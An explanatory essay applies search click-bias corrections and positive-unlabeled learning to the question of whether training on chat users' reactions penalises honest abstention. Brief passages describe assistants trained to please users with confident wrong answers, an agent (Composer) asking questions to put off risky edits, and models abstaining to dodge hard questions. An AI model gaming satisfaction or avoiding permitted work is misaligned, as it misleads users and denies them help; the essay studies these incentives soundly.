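OpenAI's guidance for users is similarly incomplete. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Even if the user has opted out, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation if they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The page doesn't say whether the company treats rephrasing a question, requesting another response or leaving suddenly as a judgement of the answer. OpenAI could train on a conversation's text without inferring such judgements, so its permission to use the text reveals little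 about which responses it rewards in training.

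## How click models separate quality from other causes of a click

A company that treats rephrasing or leaving as a judgement of a response needs to separate the response's quality from everything else that affects what users do. Click models do this for search results by describing how a click depends on a result's quality and its place on the page. The studies below cover search results and product listings, not refusals or hedged answers.

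### What people look at and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first.

That could simply mean that Google had put the better result first. In a second round with 22 students, the researchers therefore secretly altered the results for some of them, either swapping the top two or reversing the whole page. Separate judges decided which results looked more promising. The table covers the normal and swapped pages, and counts cases where a student clicked on only one of the top two results:

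| Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

The quality of the results affected clicks, but students clicked the first result more often than the second even when the second looked better. The researchers called this *trust bias*, because the students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result at the top. On the reversed pages, students also clicked results that were worse on average, presumably because the good ones were further down. A click therefore doesn't show that a result is good in absolute terms.

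A click is better evidence of how a result compares with those around it than of its quality on its own. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. In the first round, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time.

But this method finds only preferences that contradict the order on the page, because it infers a preference only when a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one. A system trained on these preferences tends to learn the reverse of the existing ranking, according to *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009).

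### The examination hypothesis

Click models usually start from the *examination hypothesis*, which assumes that people click on a result if they examine it and find it relevant. In the simplest version, the *position-based model*, the chance of examining a result depends only on its position $k$:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined at position } k)\times P(\text{relevant})$$

The first factor, the propensity, is the probability that the user sees the result. The log records only clicks, so an unclicked result may have been poor or unseen. The equation for copied chat responses, $Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$, has the same structure. The model also assumes that people click on whatever they find relevant, so it doesn't account for good abandonment, where users get what they need without clicking.

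Another weakness is that the model treats each result separately. Suppose two results are equally good, and the user clicks on the first, finds the answer and leaves. The second result gets no click, and its position is only part of the reason. The *cascade model* deals with this by assuming that people read from the top, click on the first relevant result and stop. If $R_i$ is the relevance of the result in position $i$, meaning the probability that a user finds it relevant, then

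$$P(\text{click on result } i) = R_i\prod_{j<i}(1-R_j)$$

If three results each have a relevance of 0.5, their click rates from top to bottom are 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. If the first result's relevance rises to 0.9, the second result's click rate falls to 5 percent, even though its own relevance is still 0.5.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine to compare four explanations of position bias. They found that the cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the page, and that a simple decline in attention fitted the data poorly. But the cascade model allows only one click per search.

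Chapelle and Zhang extended the cascade model to searches with several clicks. They also separated the chance that a result's title and summary attract a click from the chance that the page then satisfies the user, which they estimated from whether the user kept going through the results. For example, a page with a catchy title might attract clicks from 80 percent of the people who see it and satisfy a quarter of those, or 20 percent overall. A page with a dull title might attract 40 percent and satisfy three quarters of those, or 30 percent overall, so it would satisfy more people with half as many clicks.

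### Estimating how often people look

To work out relevance from clicks, a search engine needs the propensity for each position, which is the probability that a user looks at a result there. The average click rate at each position is a poor substitute because better results tend to appear higher up, so the average reflects both relevance and position.

A more reliable method is to move results at random. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) proposes swapping the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches. Suppose top results get clicks in 30 percent of searches when they stay in first place and 12 percent when they move to second. The results are the same in both cases, so people must examine the second position 40 percent (12/30) as often as the first. The experiment measures only such ratios, but they are enough to rank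 results. To convert the ratios into examination rates, researchers often assume that everyone examines the first result.

Swaps make the rankings slightly worse for some users and may be hard to arrange. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh, who work on the travel site Viator, explain in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) that companies often plan live experiments months ahead and may resist giving up traffic for them.

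An alternative is to use existing differences in position. For example, a company testing two rankings may have shown the same result in different positions for the same query. Comparing the result's click rates in those positions works like a swap, as long as the reason for the move had nothing to do with relevance. If a search engine moves a football club's page up on match days, the page will get more clicks partly because more people want it that day, so the estimate would exaggerate the effect of position.

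To try to hold relevance constant, Petrov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the relevance of results from 8,439 searches, then compared click rates for results with the same score in different positions. Viator shows its results in a grid, and in the second row the estimated propensity rose by about 10 percent from the third item to the fourth. A formula in which attention always falls with rank would have missed this. But the method works only if results with the same score are equally relevant on average wherever they appear.

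### Inverse propensity weighting

Once the propensities are known, *inverse propensity weighting* makes the correction by counting each click as one divided by the propensity of its position. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (2018) traces the idea to survey sampling in 1952. If people in one group are half as likely as others to end up in a survey, the researcher counts each of their answers twice.

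Suppose two results each appear in 1,000 searches, one always in first place and the other always in second:

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| People who examine the result | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clicks | 300 | 200 |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 500 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The first result gets more clicks, but the second is better, because half of the people who look at it click. In general, the estimate from $n$ searches is

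$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{e_{k_i}}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the user clicked on the result in search $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_{k_i}$ is the propensity of the position $k_i$ where it appeared. A result with relevance $R$ gets clicks at an average rate of $e_kR$, so dividing by $e_k$ gives $R$. Nobody has to know which users examined the result, but every position must have some chance of being seen.

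Search engines can use the same weights to train a ranking model, so they can learn from queries that occur only once. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles, using three weeks of clicks for training and one week of swaps to estimate the propensities. They then mixed results from two rankings on the same page and recorded which ranking attracted more clicks. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the weighted model won 87 comparisons, lost 48 and tied 83. Against a model trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102.

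### Why rarely seen positions cause trouble

The weights become very large when few people examine a position. Suppose a result with relevance 0.5 sits where only 1 percent of users look. In 1,000 searches it should get about five clicks, each counting as 100, for an estimate of 0.5. One extra click would raise the estimate to 0.6. About a quarter of the time, the result would get either two clicks or fewer, for an estimate of at most 0.2, or eight clicks or more, for an estimate of at least 0.8.

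In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, ignoring position bias worked better than weighting clicks to correct for it when there was little data. With more clicks, the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on complete human judgements, while the unweighted model barely improved, because more data reduces random noise but not systematic bias.

A common remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each click in the example counts as 10 instead of 100. The estimate becomes ten times less noisy, but its average falls to 0.05, below the true value of 0.5. In the same simulations, overestimating small propensities did less harm than underestimating them, which is one reason clipping can help.

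*Doubly robust estimation* reduces this problem by predicting relevance and then using the data to correct the prediction. In a survey, the researcher knows who replied, and can compare each reply with the prediction and weight the difference. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated chances of replying are right, hence the name.

Search logs don't show who examined a result, so a version for clicks has to compare the actual clicks with the number that the prediction implies. With a predicted relevance of $m$ and a minimum propensity of $\tau$, the estimate is

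$$\hat{R} = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i-e_{k_i}m}{\max(e_{k_i},\tau)}$$

If the model predicts a relevance of 0.4 for the result that 1 percent of users see, the predicted number of clicks in 1,000 searches is four. If users click five times, the extra click counts as 10 clicks and raises the relevance estimate by 0.01, to 0.41. This estimate is much closer to 0.5 than the clipped estimate of 0.05, and much less noisy than the estimate without clipping.

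The improvement depends on a good prediction. If the model had predicted 0.9, five clicks would have lowered the estimate only to 0.86. This version also needs accurate propensities to calculate the expected clicks, so it offers less protection than the method does in surveys. Without a minimum propensity, $m$ cancels out and the formula becomes ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

### Trust bias and the affine correction

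Position can affect what people think of a result as well as whether they see it. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a model in which people sometimes click on irrelevant results, and do so more often near the top because they trust the ranking. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, write the model as

$$P(\text{click}) = a_kR + b_k$$

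Here $b_k$ is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result in position $k$, and $a_k$ is the extra click rate for a completely relevant one. If people examine the position with probability $e_k$, and then click with probability $\epsilon_k^{+}$ on a relevant result and $\epsilon_k^{-}$ on an irrelevant one, then $a_k = e_k(\epsilon_k^{+}-\epsilon_k^{-})$ and $b_k = e_k\epsilon_k^{-}$. Solving for relevance gives the *affine correction*, so called because it both subtracts and divides:

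$$R = \frac{P(\text{click})-b_k}{a_k}$$

Suppose the click rates are still 30 percent in first place and 20 percent in second, and the examination rates are also the same as before. People click on every relevant result they examine, but they also click on 20 percent of the irrelevant results they examine in first place and 5 percent of those in second. Then $a_1$ is 0.8 and $b_1$ is 0.2, so the first result's relevance is only 0.125, and most of its clicks came from trust. For the second result, $a_2$ is 0.38 and $b_2$ is 0.02, so its relevance is about 0.47.

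Trust bias would also distort the swap experiment. Moving the first result to second place would now cut its click rate from 30 to about 7 percent, because fewer people would see it and those who did would trust it less. Someone who attributed the whole drop to examination would estimate the second position's propensity as about 0.23 instead of 0.4.

Changing the weights can't fix this. Four results with the trust levels from the example show why:

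| Result | Position | True relevance | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0 | 20% |
| B | Second | 0.1 | 5.8% |
| C | First | 0.9 | 92% |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 32.4% |

Ranking B above A requires a click in second place to count at least 3.4 times as much as one in first place, but ranking C above D requires it to count less than 2.9 times as much, so no single weight can do both. Vardasbi and colleagues prove more generally that inverse propensity weighting can't remove trust bias when nothing is known about relevance in advance. Their proof also covers the weighting method that Agarwal and colleagues designed for trust bias, although that method improved search through emails and other personal documents.

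The affine correction works because it also uses searches without a click. For a result ranked first, each click adds 1 to the total and each search without a click subtracts 0.25. With 300 clicks in 1,000 searches, the total is 300 − 175 = 125. Dividing by the 1,000 searches gives a relevance of 0.125.

Mistaken clicks harm ranking only if their rate varies by position. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel show that ordinary weighting still favours the right order if people click on the irrelevant results they examine equally often at every position.

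### What the corrections can't recover

Inverse propensity weighting and the affine correction both give each click or missing click a value based on how the result appeared, then average those values. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) proves that an estimate of this kind can be right on average only if the click rate has the form $aR+b$, where $R$ is the result's relevance and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on it.

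The cascade model meets this condition, because the chance that someone reaches a result depends only on the results above it. The condition fails if people look at the whole page and choose one result, with each result's chance equal to its share of the total relevance. If the other results have a total relevance of 0.01, raising a result's relevance from 0.01 to 0.1 increases its click rate from 50 to 91 percent, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds just 8 points. Because click rate doesn't rise in a straight line with relevance, no correction of this type can recover relevance exactly.

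Even when the form of the model is right, the data may not contain enough information. Oosterhuis gives an example with two rankings of four results, in which the position-based model fits the click rates perfectly. The last two columns are two of the many possible solutions:

| Result | Click rate in ranking 1 | Click rate in ranking 2 | Relevance if 50% examine third place | Relevance if 80% examine third place |
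|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (first) | 72% (second) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 64% (second) | 80% (first) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 40% (third) | 10% (fourth) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 5% (fourth) | 20% (third) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

C may be as good as B or much worse. Repeating these two rankings wouldn't settle it, however many times it was done, because C and D never appear in the top two places. A ranking that put either of them there would make the comparison possible. In the extreme case, a result always appears in the same position, and its quality can't be separated from the effect of that position without outside information.

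### The test on Baidu's logs

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on clicks simulated with the same model that the correction assumes. The Chinese search engine Baidu released a harder test, with real clicks from 1.2 billion search sessions and expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the first experiments on this data, four corrections performed no better overall than training on raw clicks.

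In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected flaws in those experiments, partly because a random ordering scored higher than the trained models. They cleaned the data, re-estimated the propensities and tuned the methods more carefully. The scores below add up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, with less weight on lower positions. "Small model" means a ranking model trained on top of a finished language model, and "language model" means one trained on clicks from the start.

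| What the researchers trained | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, scoring each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| Small model, comparing results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Language model, scoring each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Language model, comparing results on a page | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The corrections made little difference to the small models, and inverse propensity weighting made both language models clearly worse. Training a model to compare results helped more than any correction. A random order scored 6.69, while BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks.

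The corrections helped the models predict clicks. When the language model scored each result separately, the best correction cut its prediction error from 0.227 to 0.218 on a standard measure. Hager and colleagues also found strong position bias in the logs, and four methods of estimating it gave similar results. The corrections therefore seem to have captured a real effect without producing rankings that experts preferred.

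The test may be part of the explanation. The models learned from results that Baidu had ranked in its top ten, but the experts also rated documents from much further down. Only about 13 percent of the experts' queries appeared in the training data. Hager and colleagues also think results probably changed position because Baidu's ranking used extra contextual information, not because of random variation. That could make the propensities they estimated from those changes less reliable.

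Another possibility is that users and experts value different things. If so, even a perfect correction for position would only show what users would click if they saw every result, which could include pages that experts rate poorly. The live test on scientific articles measured success by users' clicks, so it couldn't have detected such a disagreement.

More recent work suggests that clicks still contain useful information about quality. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on clicks with models trained on a language model's relevance ratings, using data from Baidu and another Chinese search engine. Click-trained models did better on common queries, apparently because clicks reflect a page's authority and quality as well as whether its text matches the query. Models trained on the ratings did better on rarer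 queries, which have too few clicks to average out the noise, and were better at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Training on both improved the rankings for common and rare queries.

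## Whether these corrections can protect honest abstention

Click models can separate quality from position because moving a search result changes how many people see it but leaves the result itself the same. A chat assistant usually shows one response, which the user almost always sees, so the bias against "I don't know" must have other causes. There are three likely ones:

- Assistants abstain more often on hard questions, which tend to leave users dissatisfied whatever the response.
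- Users rarely copy or like an abstention, even when they are glad of it.
- Users miss mistakes in confident answers, or prefer a confident answer even when they doubt it.

Statistical corrections can adjust for hard questions fairly well, but they need strong assumptions to adjust for missing reactions. They can't correct for mistakes that users didn't notice, because the log doesn't contain the necessary information. No published study appears to have tested these corrections on honest abstentions or hedged answers, so most of the examples here use invented numbers.

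### Abstentions on hard questions

Suppose half of users' questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant abstains mostly on the hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant abstains | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| User asks again after an answer | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| User asks again after an abstention | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nine out of ten abstentions were on hard questions, where answering would have gone slightly worse. The totals don't account for difficulty, so they misleadingly suggest that abstaining makes users much more likely to ask again.

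Inverse propensity weighting can correct this. If $\pi_i$ is the model's probability of abstaining in conversation $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the user asked again after an answer and 0 otherwise, the corrected rate for answers is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}$$

The weights make the answered questions resemble the abstained ones in difficulty. In the example, an answer to a hard question gets a weight of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and an answer to an easy one gets 0.05/0.95, or 0.05. The corrected rate for answers is 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for abstentions, so abstaining did no harm.

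A search company has to estimate how often people look at each position in the results, but an AI company can run its own model on the same conversation a hundred times and count the abstentions. For a given conversation, whether the model abstains depends only on random sampling, so an impatient user is as likely to get an abstention as a patient one who wrote the same thing. To rerun the model this way, the company needs to keep the exact version of the model and its full input, including any notes about the user.

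A simpler remedy is to compare different responses to the same prompt, as Chatbot Arena does. This avoids estimating probabilities, but it works only for prompts that have received both an answer and an abstention.

Neither method works for a question on which the model always abstains. *Debiased Recommendation Beyond the Positive Propensity Assumption* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in delivery apps, which may never show restaurants more than 10 kilometres away. It proves that inverse propensity weighting gives biased results when some items have no chance of being seen. Doubly robust estimation also fails because it relies entirely on its predictions for those items.

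A company could create the missing comparisons by occasionally giving a guess where the model would have abstained. But it would be showing people answers it has reason to think are wrong, which is hard to defend for anything more serious than trivia. If the company marked the guess as uncertain, it would be testing a hedged answer instead of a plain one.

Even a fair comparison may favour guessing. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people saw correct answers, false answers and refusals for the same set of questions, so harder questions can't explain why refusals got the lowest ratings.

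### Satisfied users who don't react

A user who is glad to hear "I don't know" still has little reason to copy it. If training treats every uncopied response as disliked, it will penalise abstentions that users appreciated.

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to prevent this. It uses their equation $Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$, in which a user copies a response only if they like it and also act on that opinion. Every response then belongs to one of four groups:

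| Did the user like it? | Did the user act on that opinion? | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copied |
| No | Yes | Not copied |
| Yes | No | Not copied |
| No | No | Not copied |

A copied response can belong to only one group, but an uncopied one could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each with two small neural networks that sit on top of a language model. One predicts the probability $p$ that the user likes the response, and the other predicts the probability $t$ that the user acts. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that a user liked an uncopied response is

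$$P(Y^{*}=1\mid Y=0)=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.2, this comes to 55 percent. For the next update, the response counts as 55 percent liked and 45 percent disliked, instead of entirely disliked. A matching calculation updates the estimate of $t$. Training alternates between working out the groups and adjusting the two networks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of responses with existing ratings. The table shows R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true ratings and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

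| Data | Uncopied responses treated as disliked | Inverse propensity weighting | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM performed much better than the simple approach of treating missing reactions as dislike, and slightly better than the strongest earlier methods. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over the simple approach was about 0.65 when only a tenth of liked responses drew a reaction, and about 0.10 when nine tenths did. The larger advantage when reactions are rare is encouraging for abstentions, which probably draw few positive reactions.

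But although several of the researchers work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, they simulated the reactions from the existing ratings so that they could compare the model's predictions with the truth. By their description, the chance of a reaction depended only on whether the rating was good, so every liked response was equally likely to get a reaction. The method was designed for cases where people copy liked factual answers but not liked small talk, and the simulation left out that difference. It also had no separate group of abstentions that people liked but almost never copied.

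One experiment does concern safety refusals. The researchers trained assistants with reward models built from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. A Qwen model trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93 for safety on a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.84 when the reward model treated missing reactions as dislike. In this simulation, users liked safe responses by definition. Real users often complain about safety refusals, so the result doesn't show that the method would protect those refusals in a live product.

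Wang and colleagues also assume that every positive signal is genuine, and leave mistaken clicks to future work. The assumption matters more if a company applies the method to complaints. The company could treat a reworded question as definite dissatisfaction and the absence of one as ambiguous, but people also reword questions after an abstention they found reasonable. ImplicitRM would then count those rewordings as genuine complaints.

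Wang, Pan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, pursue the same broad goal in *CausalRM*. They propose learning reward models from the feedback users leave in ordinary use, because collecting judgements from annotators under controlled conditions is expensive. Any method of this kind still needs grounds for treating a missing reaction as silence rather than dislike, and those grounds are hard to find when the assistant has abstained.

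### Why uncopied abstentions remain ambiguous

Suppose users copy 1 percent of abstentions. They might like all of them and copy 1 percent of those they like, or like only 1 percent and copy every one of those. The log would look the same either way. If nobody copies an abstention, users could like any share of them, and the log would still look the same.

Suppose ImplicitRM's update rule is applied to abstentions with their own estimates of $p$ and $t$, and users never copy an abstention. If the initial estimates are that users like 60 percent of abstentions and act on 20 percent of their opinions, repeated updates settle at 50 percent liked and no action. If the initial estimates are 20 percent liked and 60 percent action, the updates settle at none liked and 50 percent action. Both results fit the log perfectly, so more data wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

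In practice the networks learn from all responses together, so the estimate for an abstention would also depend on which other responses it resembles. If the network represents "I don't know" much like a short, unhelpful answer, the estimate may be similarly low. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased when its estimated group probabilities are correct, but for abstentions those probabilities can't be determined from the log.

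Statisticians met the same problem in medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but don't prove that other patients are healthy. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a missing diagnosis could mean either that the patient is probably healthy or that doctors were unlikely to test for the disease. The assumption that everybody gets tested, so that a missing diagnosis means a healthy patient, always fits the data perfectly. The equivalent assumption for chat is that users copy everything they like, which would mean that nobody likes an abstention.

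To rule out such solutions, Bekker and Davis suggest finding cases whose true status is certain. For example, a web page with a "buy" button is commercial whether or not anybody has labelled it. If people had labelled 30 percent of pages with the button, a commercial page of that kind would have a 30 percent chance of being labelled. A company would need a similar set of abstentions that users certainly liked, and users would have to copy at least a few of them. It is hard to think of a set that the company could identify from the responses alone.

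Their algorithm also lowers the estimated chance of labelling at each step, so it counts more unlabelled cases as positive. Doing this for chat would help abstentions, but it would equally help bad answers that nobody copied.

Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for both probabilities. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the parameters can be recovered if both are logistic functions, which rise along an S-shaped curve as a weighted sum of features increases. But *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the data then determine the two curves but not which probability each one represents. The paper resolves this by assuming that one curve has larger weights than the other. In a chat log, one curve might fall sharply for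 abstentions while the other stays level, and the company would have to assume which one represents what users like. If it chose wrongly, it would mistake users' reluctance to copy abstentions for dislike of them.

A logistic curve also never reaches zero, so this approach rules out in advance a kind of response that nobody copies.

Search engines can avoid such assumptions by swapping two results, but an assistant can't make "I don't know" easier to copy without changing the response. If it added a useful list of archives, users might copy the list, but they would be reacting to the list. For cases with no chance of a reaction, Xiao and colleagues assume that similar items have similar true values, so they can calculate a range for an item nobody could see. The closest matches for an abstention are probably other abstentions, whose values are also unknown.

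### Mistakes that users miss

Even a perfect estimate of user satisfaction would give a high score to an answer with an invented architect's name if the user was pleased with it and didn't notice the mistake. To correct this, a company would have to use how often answers satisfy people to estimate how often they are right.

The affine correction for trust bias can be adapted to do that. Suppose users have the following reactions to plain and hedged answers:

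| | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied when the answer is right | 90% | 80% |
| Users satisfied when the answer is wrong | 75% | 40% |
| Answers that are right | 40% | 60% |
| Users satisfied overall | 81% | 64% |

Training on satisfaction would favour the plain answers, although they are wrong more often. If the reaction rates are known, the share of right answers is

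$$\frac{\text{share satisfied}-\text{share satisfied when wrong}}{\text{share satisfied when right}-\text{share satisfied when wrong}}$$

For plain answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.81 − 0.75)/(0.90 − 0.75), or 0.4. For hedged answers, it is (0.64 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40), or 0.6. The correction recovers the true accuracy and reverses the ranking, putting hedged answers ahead.

To use it in training, a company could score each reaction according to whether the answer was plain or hedged. For a plain answer, satisfaction would score 1.67 and dissatisfaction −5. For a hedged answer, the scores would be 1.5 and −1. Dissatisfaction with a plain answer gets the largest penalty because it is one of the few signs that the answer was wrong.

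The reaction rates are hard to measure. To learn how many people are satisfied with a wrong answer, the company has to know which answers were wrong, and the log doesn't record that. Somebody has to check a sample of answers against reliable sources.

The results are also very sensitive to errors in those rates. If the company put satisfaction with wrong plain answers at 78 percent instead of 75, it would estimate that 25 percent of plain answers were right; if it put satisfaction at 72 percent, it would estimate 50 percent. Measuring the rate to within three points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 800 wrong answers. Since 60 percent of plain answers are wrong in the example, the company would have to check more than 1,300 plain answers to find that many.

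The correction multiplies random noise as well. Satisfaction with plain answers differs by only 15 points between right and wrong ones, so dividing by 0.15 makes any random error nearly seven times larger. With 1,000 reactions, the estimate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Reducing that margin to five points would take roughly 10,500 reactions, while experts who could tell right answers from wrong ones would need to check only about 370 answers. If users never noticed a mistake, the two satisfaction rates would be equal and the correction would fail because it would divide by zero.

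The measured rates are useful only while they stay the same. Oosterhuis shows for search that two items displayed in the same way must share the same correction. Plain answers about code and about local history look alike, but users catch far more of the mistakes in code. Suppose 88 percent of users are satisfied with a wrong answer about local history, and 40 percent of those answers are right. Overall satisfaction is then just under 89 percent. A correction that assumes the usual 75 percent satisfaction with wrong answers would put the accuracy of the local history answers at 92 percent, making the assistant's least reliable answers look like some of its best. The company would need separate rates for each subject, each measured on its own set of checked answers.

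Training can also change the rates. Wen and colleagues measured falls in detection of 18 to 24 percentage points, which would make rates from before training useless.

The correction also leaves abstentions without a score, because it estimates how often an answer is right, and "I don't know" is never right in that sense. The company could score right answers as 1, wrong ones as −1 and abstentions as 0. The plain answers in the example would then average −0.2 and the hedged ones 0.2, so abstaining would have been better on average than giving the plain answers. But that conclusion depends on how heavily the company thinks mistakes should be penalized, which it can't determine from reaction rates.

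### Checked samples and later outcomes

A small number of reliable judgements can improve a large amount of biased data. In recommendation systems, *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that train on two levels. The system learns to predict preferences from biased ratings, using estimated propensities as weights, and adjusts those propensities so that its predictions better match a few unbiased ratings.

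To check how users judge abstentions, a company could pick conversations at random and ask the users whether the response was acceptable. Amazon asked Alexa customers a similar question but skipped it after apologies, which are the cases that matter most here. If the assistant abstains in 1 percent of responses, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 100 abstentions, so the company should sample abstentions more heavily and reduce their weight afterwards.

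Asking users whether they were satisfied would help identify satisfied people who don't react, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant should have abstained. Experts could judge that, or the company could test whether the model usually answers the question correctly. Users and experts may disagree, and combining their verdicts into a single label would hide that.

Companies can also wait for later evidence. A program may fail its tests, an edit may disappear from the code, or a user may return a week later to complain. These outcomes can reveal mistakes that the user missed at first, but only for tasks that leave a trace. If a company learns of 5 percent of the assistant's mistakes this way, it would have to penalise each one twenty times as heavily to get the right average penalty. A handful of complaints would then dominate the training. The company would still need to know that it detected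 the same share of mistakes for every kind of question.

### A direct reward for abstaining

The most reliable way to reward honest abstention is to train on questions whose answers a computer can check. Reinforced Hesitation, a method by Mohamadi and colleagues, adds an instruction to each problem allowing the model to reply "I don't know". It then compares the response with the correct answer and scores it as in the exam proposal by Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty for wrong answers and zero for abstaining. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-scoring responses more likely. A response in the wrong format loses half as much as a wrong answer, so the model can't avoid a penalty by giving a reply that can't be marked.

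The training taught the models to abstain on problems they were likely to get wrong. Without a penalty, a small Qwen model got 84 percent of logic puzzles right. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on some of them, and 95 percent of its remaining answers were right. With a penalty of 10, that share rose above 99 percent.

The model took time to become selective. With the penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300 this had fallen to 10 percent, while it still abstained on over 95 percent of the hard ones. A developer who stopped training early would have had a model that abstained on almost everything, and might have concluded that the method didn't work.

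All of this concerns only abstention, since the reward has no category for a hedged answer. It also depends on exact checking, which Mohamadi and colleagues hope future work will move beyond. In one test, the benefits of training on one set of medical questions carried over to a different set. No one has tested whether a model trained on puzzles or exam questions would also admit ignorance about a bandstand.

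### Combining honesty with user feedback

Companies that train on user reactions could add an honesty reward of this kind, in the way Meta combined hearts with a separate safety reward. How much protection it gives depends on the weights. Take the earlier example in which users notice 30 percent of mistakes, and give the assistant one point whenever the user doesn't ask again. On its own, this reward never favours abstaining. Now add an honesty reward of 1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones and 0 for abstentions:

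| Weight on honesty | Weight on user reactions | Abstaining scores better if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | never |
| 20% | 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

A small honesty reward stops only the guesses least likely to be right. With equal weights, the developer could raise the penalty for wrong answers to 1.59, so that the assistant answers only when it is at least 50 percent confident. But if users notice 90 percent of mistakes, the same threshold requires a penalty of only 1.17. A penalty chosen for local history would therefore make the assistant too cautious about code, where users notice more mistakes.

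The honesty reward also has to apply to the right conversations. A reward limited to puzzles would leave honest abstention on ordinary questions unprotected, as Meta's safety reward did, unless the assistant generalised beyond puzzles. The most useful checkable questions would resemble those users ask, including questions about obscure facts that the assistant is unlikely to know.

Another option is to correct user labels directly. Peng and colleagues protected safety refusals by having a language model overturn unfair complaints, and a similar reviewer could overturn complaints about justified abstentions. The reviewer would need to know whether the assistant could have answered the question, and asking the assistant several times would give some indication. If it names a different architect each time it is asked who designed a building, it was probably right to abstain. Consistent answers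 are weaker evidence that it should have answered, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Protecting abstention gives a model an incentive to abstain when a task is hard. Composer did something similar when it asked questions to put off risky edits, and a chat assistant with a fixed reward for "I don't know" could give that answer to avoid hard questions.

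The results of Mohamadi and colleagues on competition mathematics show what different amounts of caution cost:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the mistakes and about one correct answer per hundred problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 mistakes per hundred problems, but also about 25 correct answers, or seven for every mistake avoided. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for questions about medicine doses, but not for homework.

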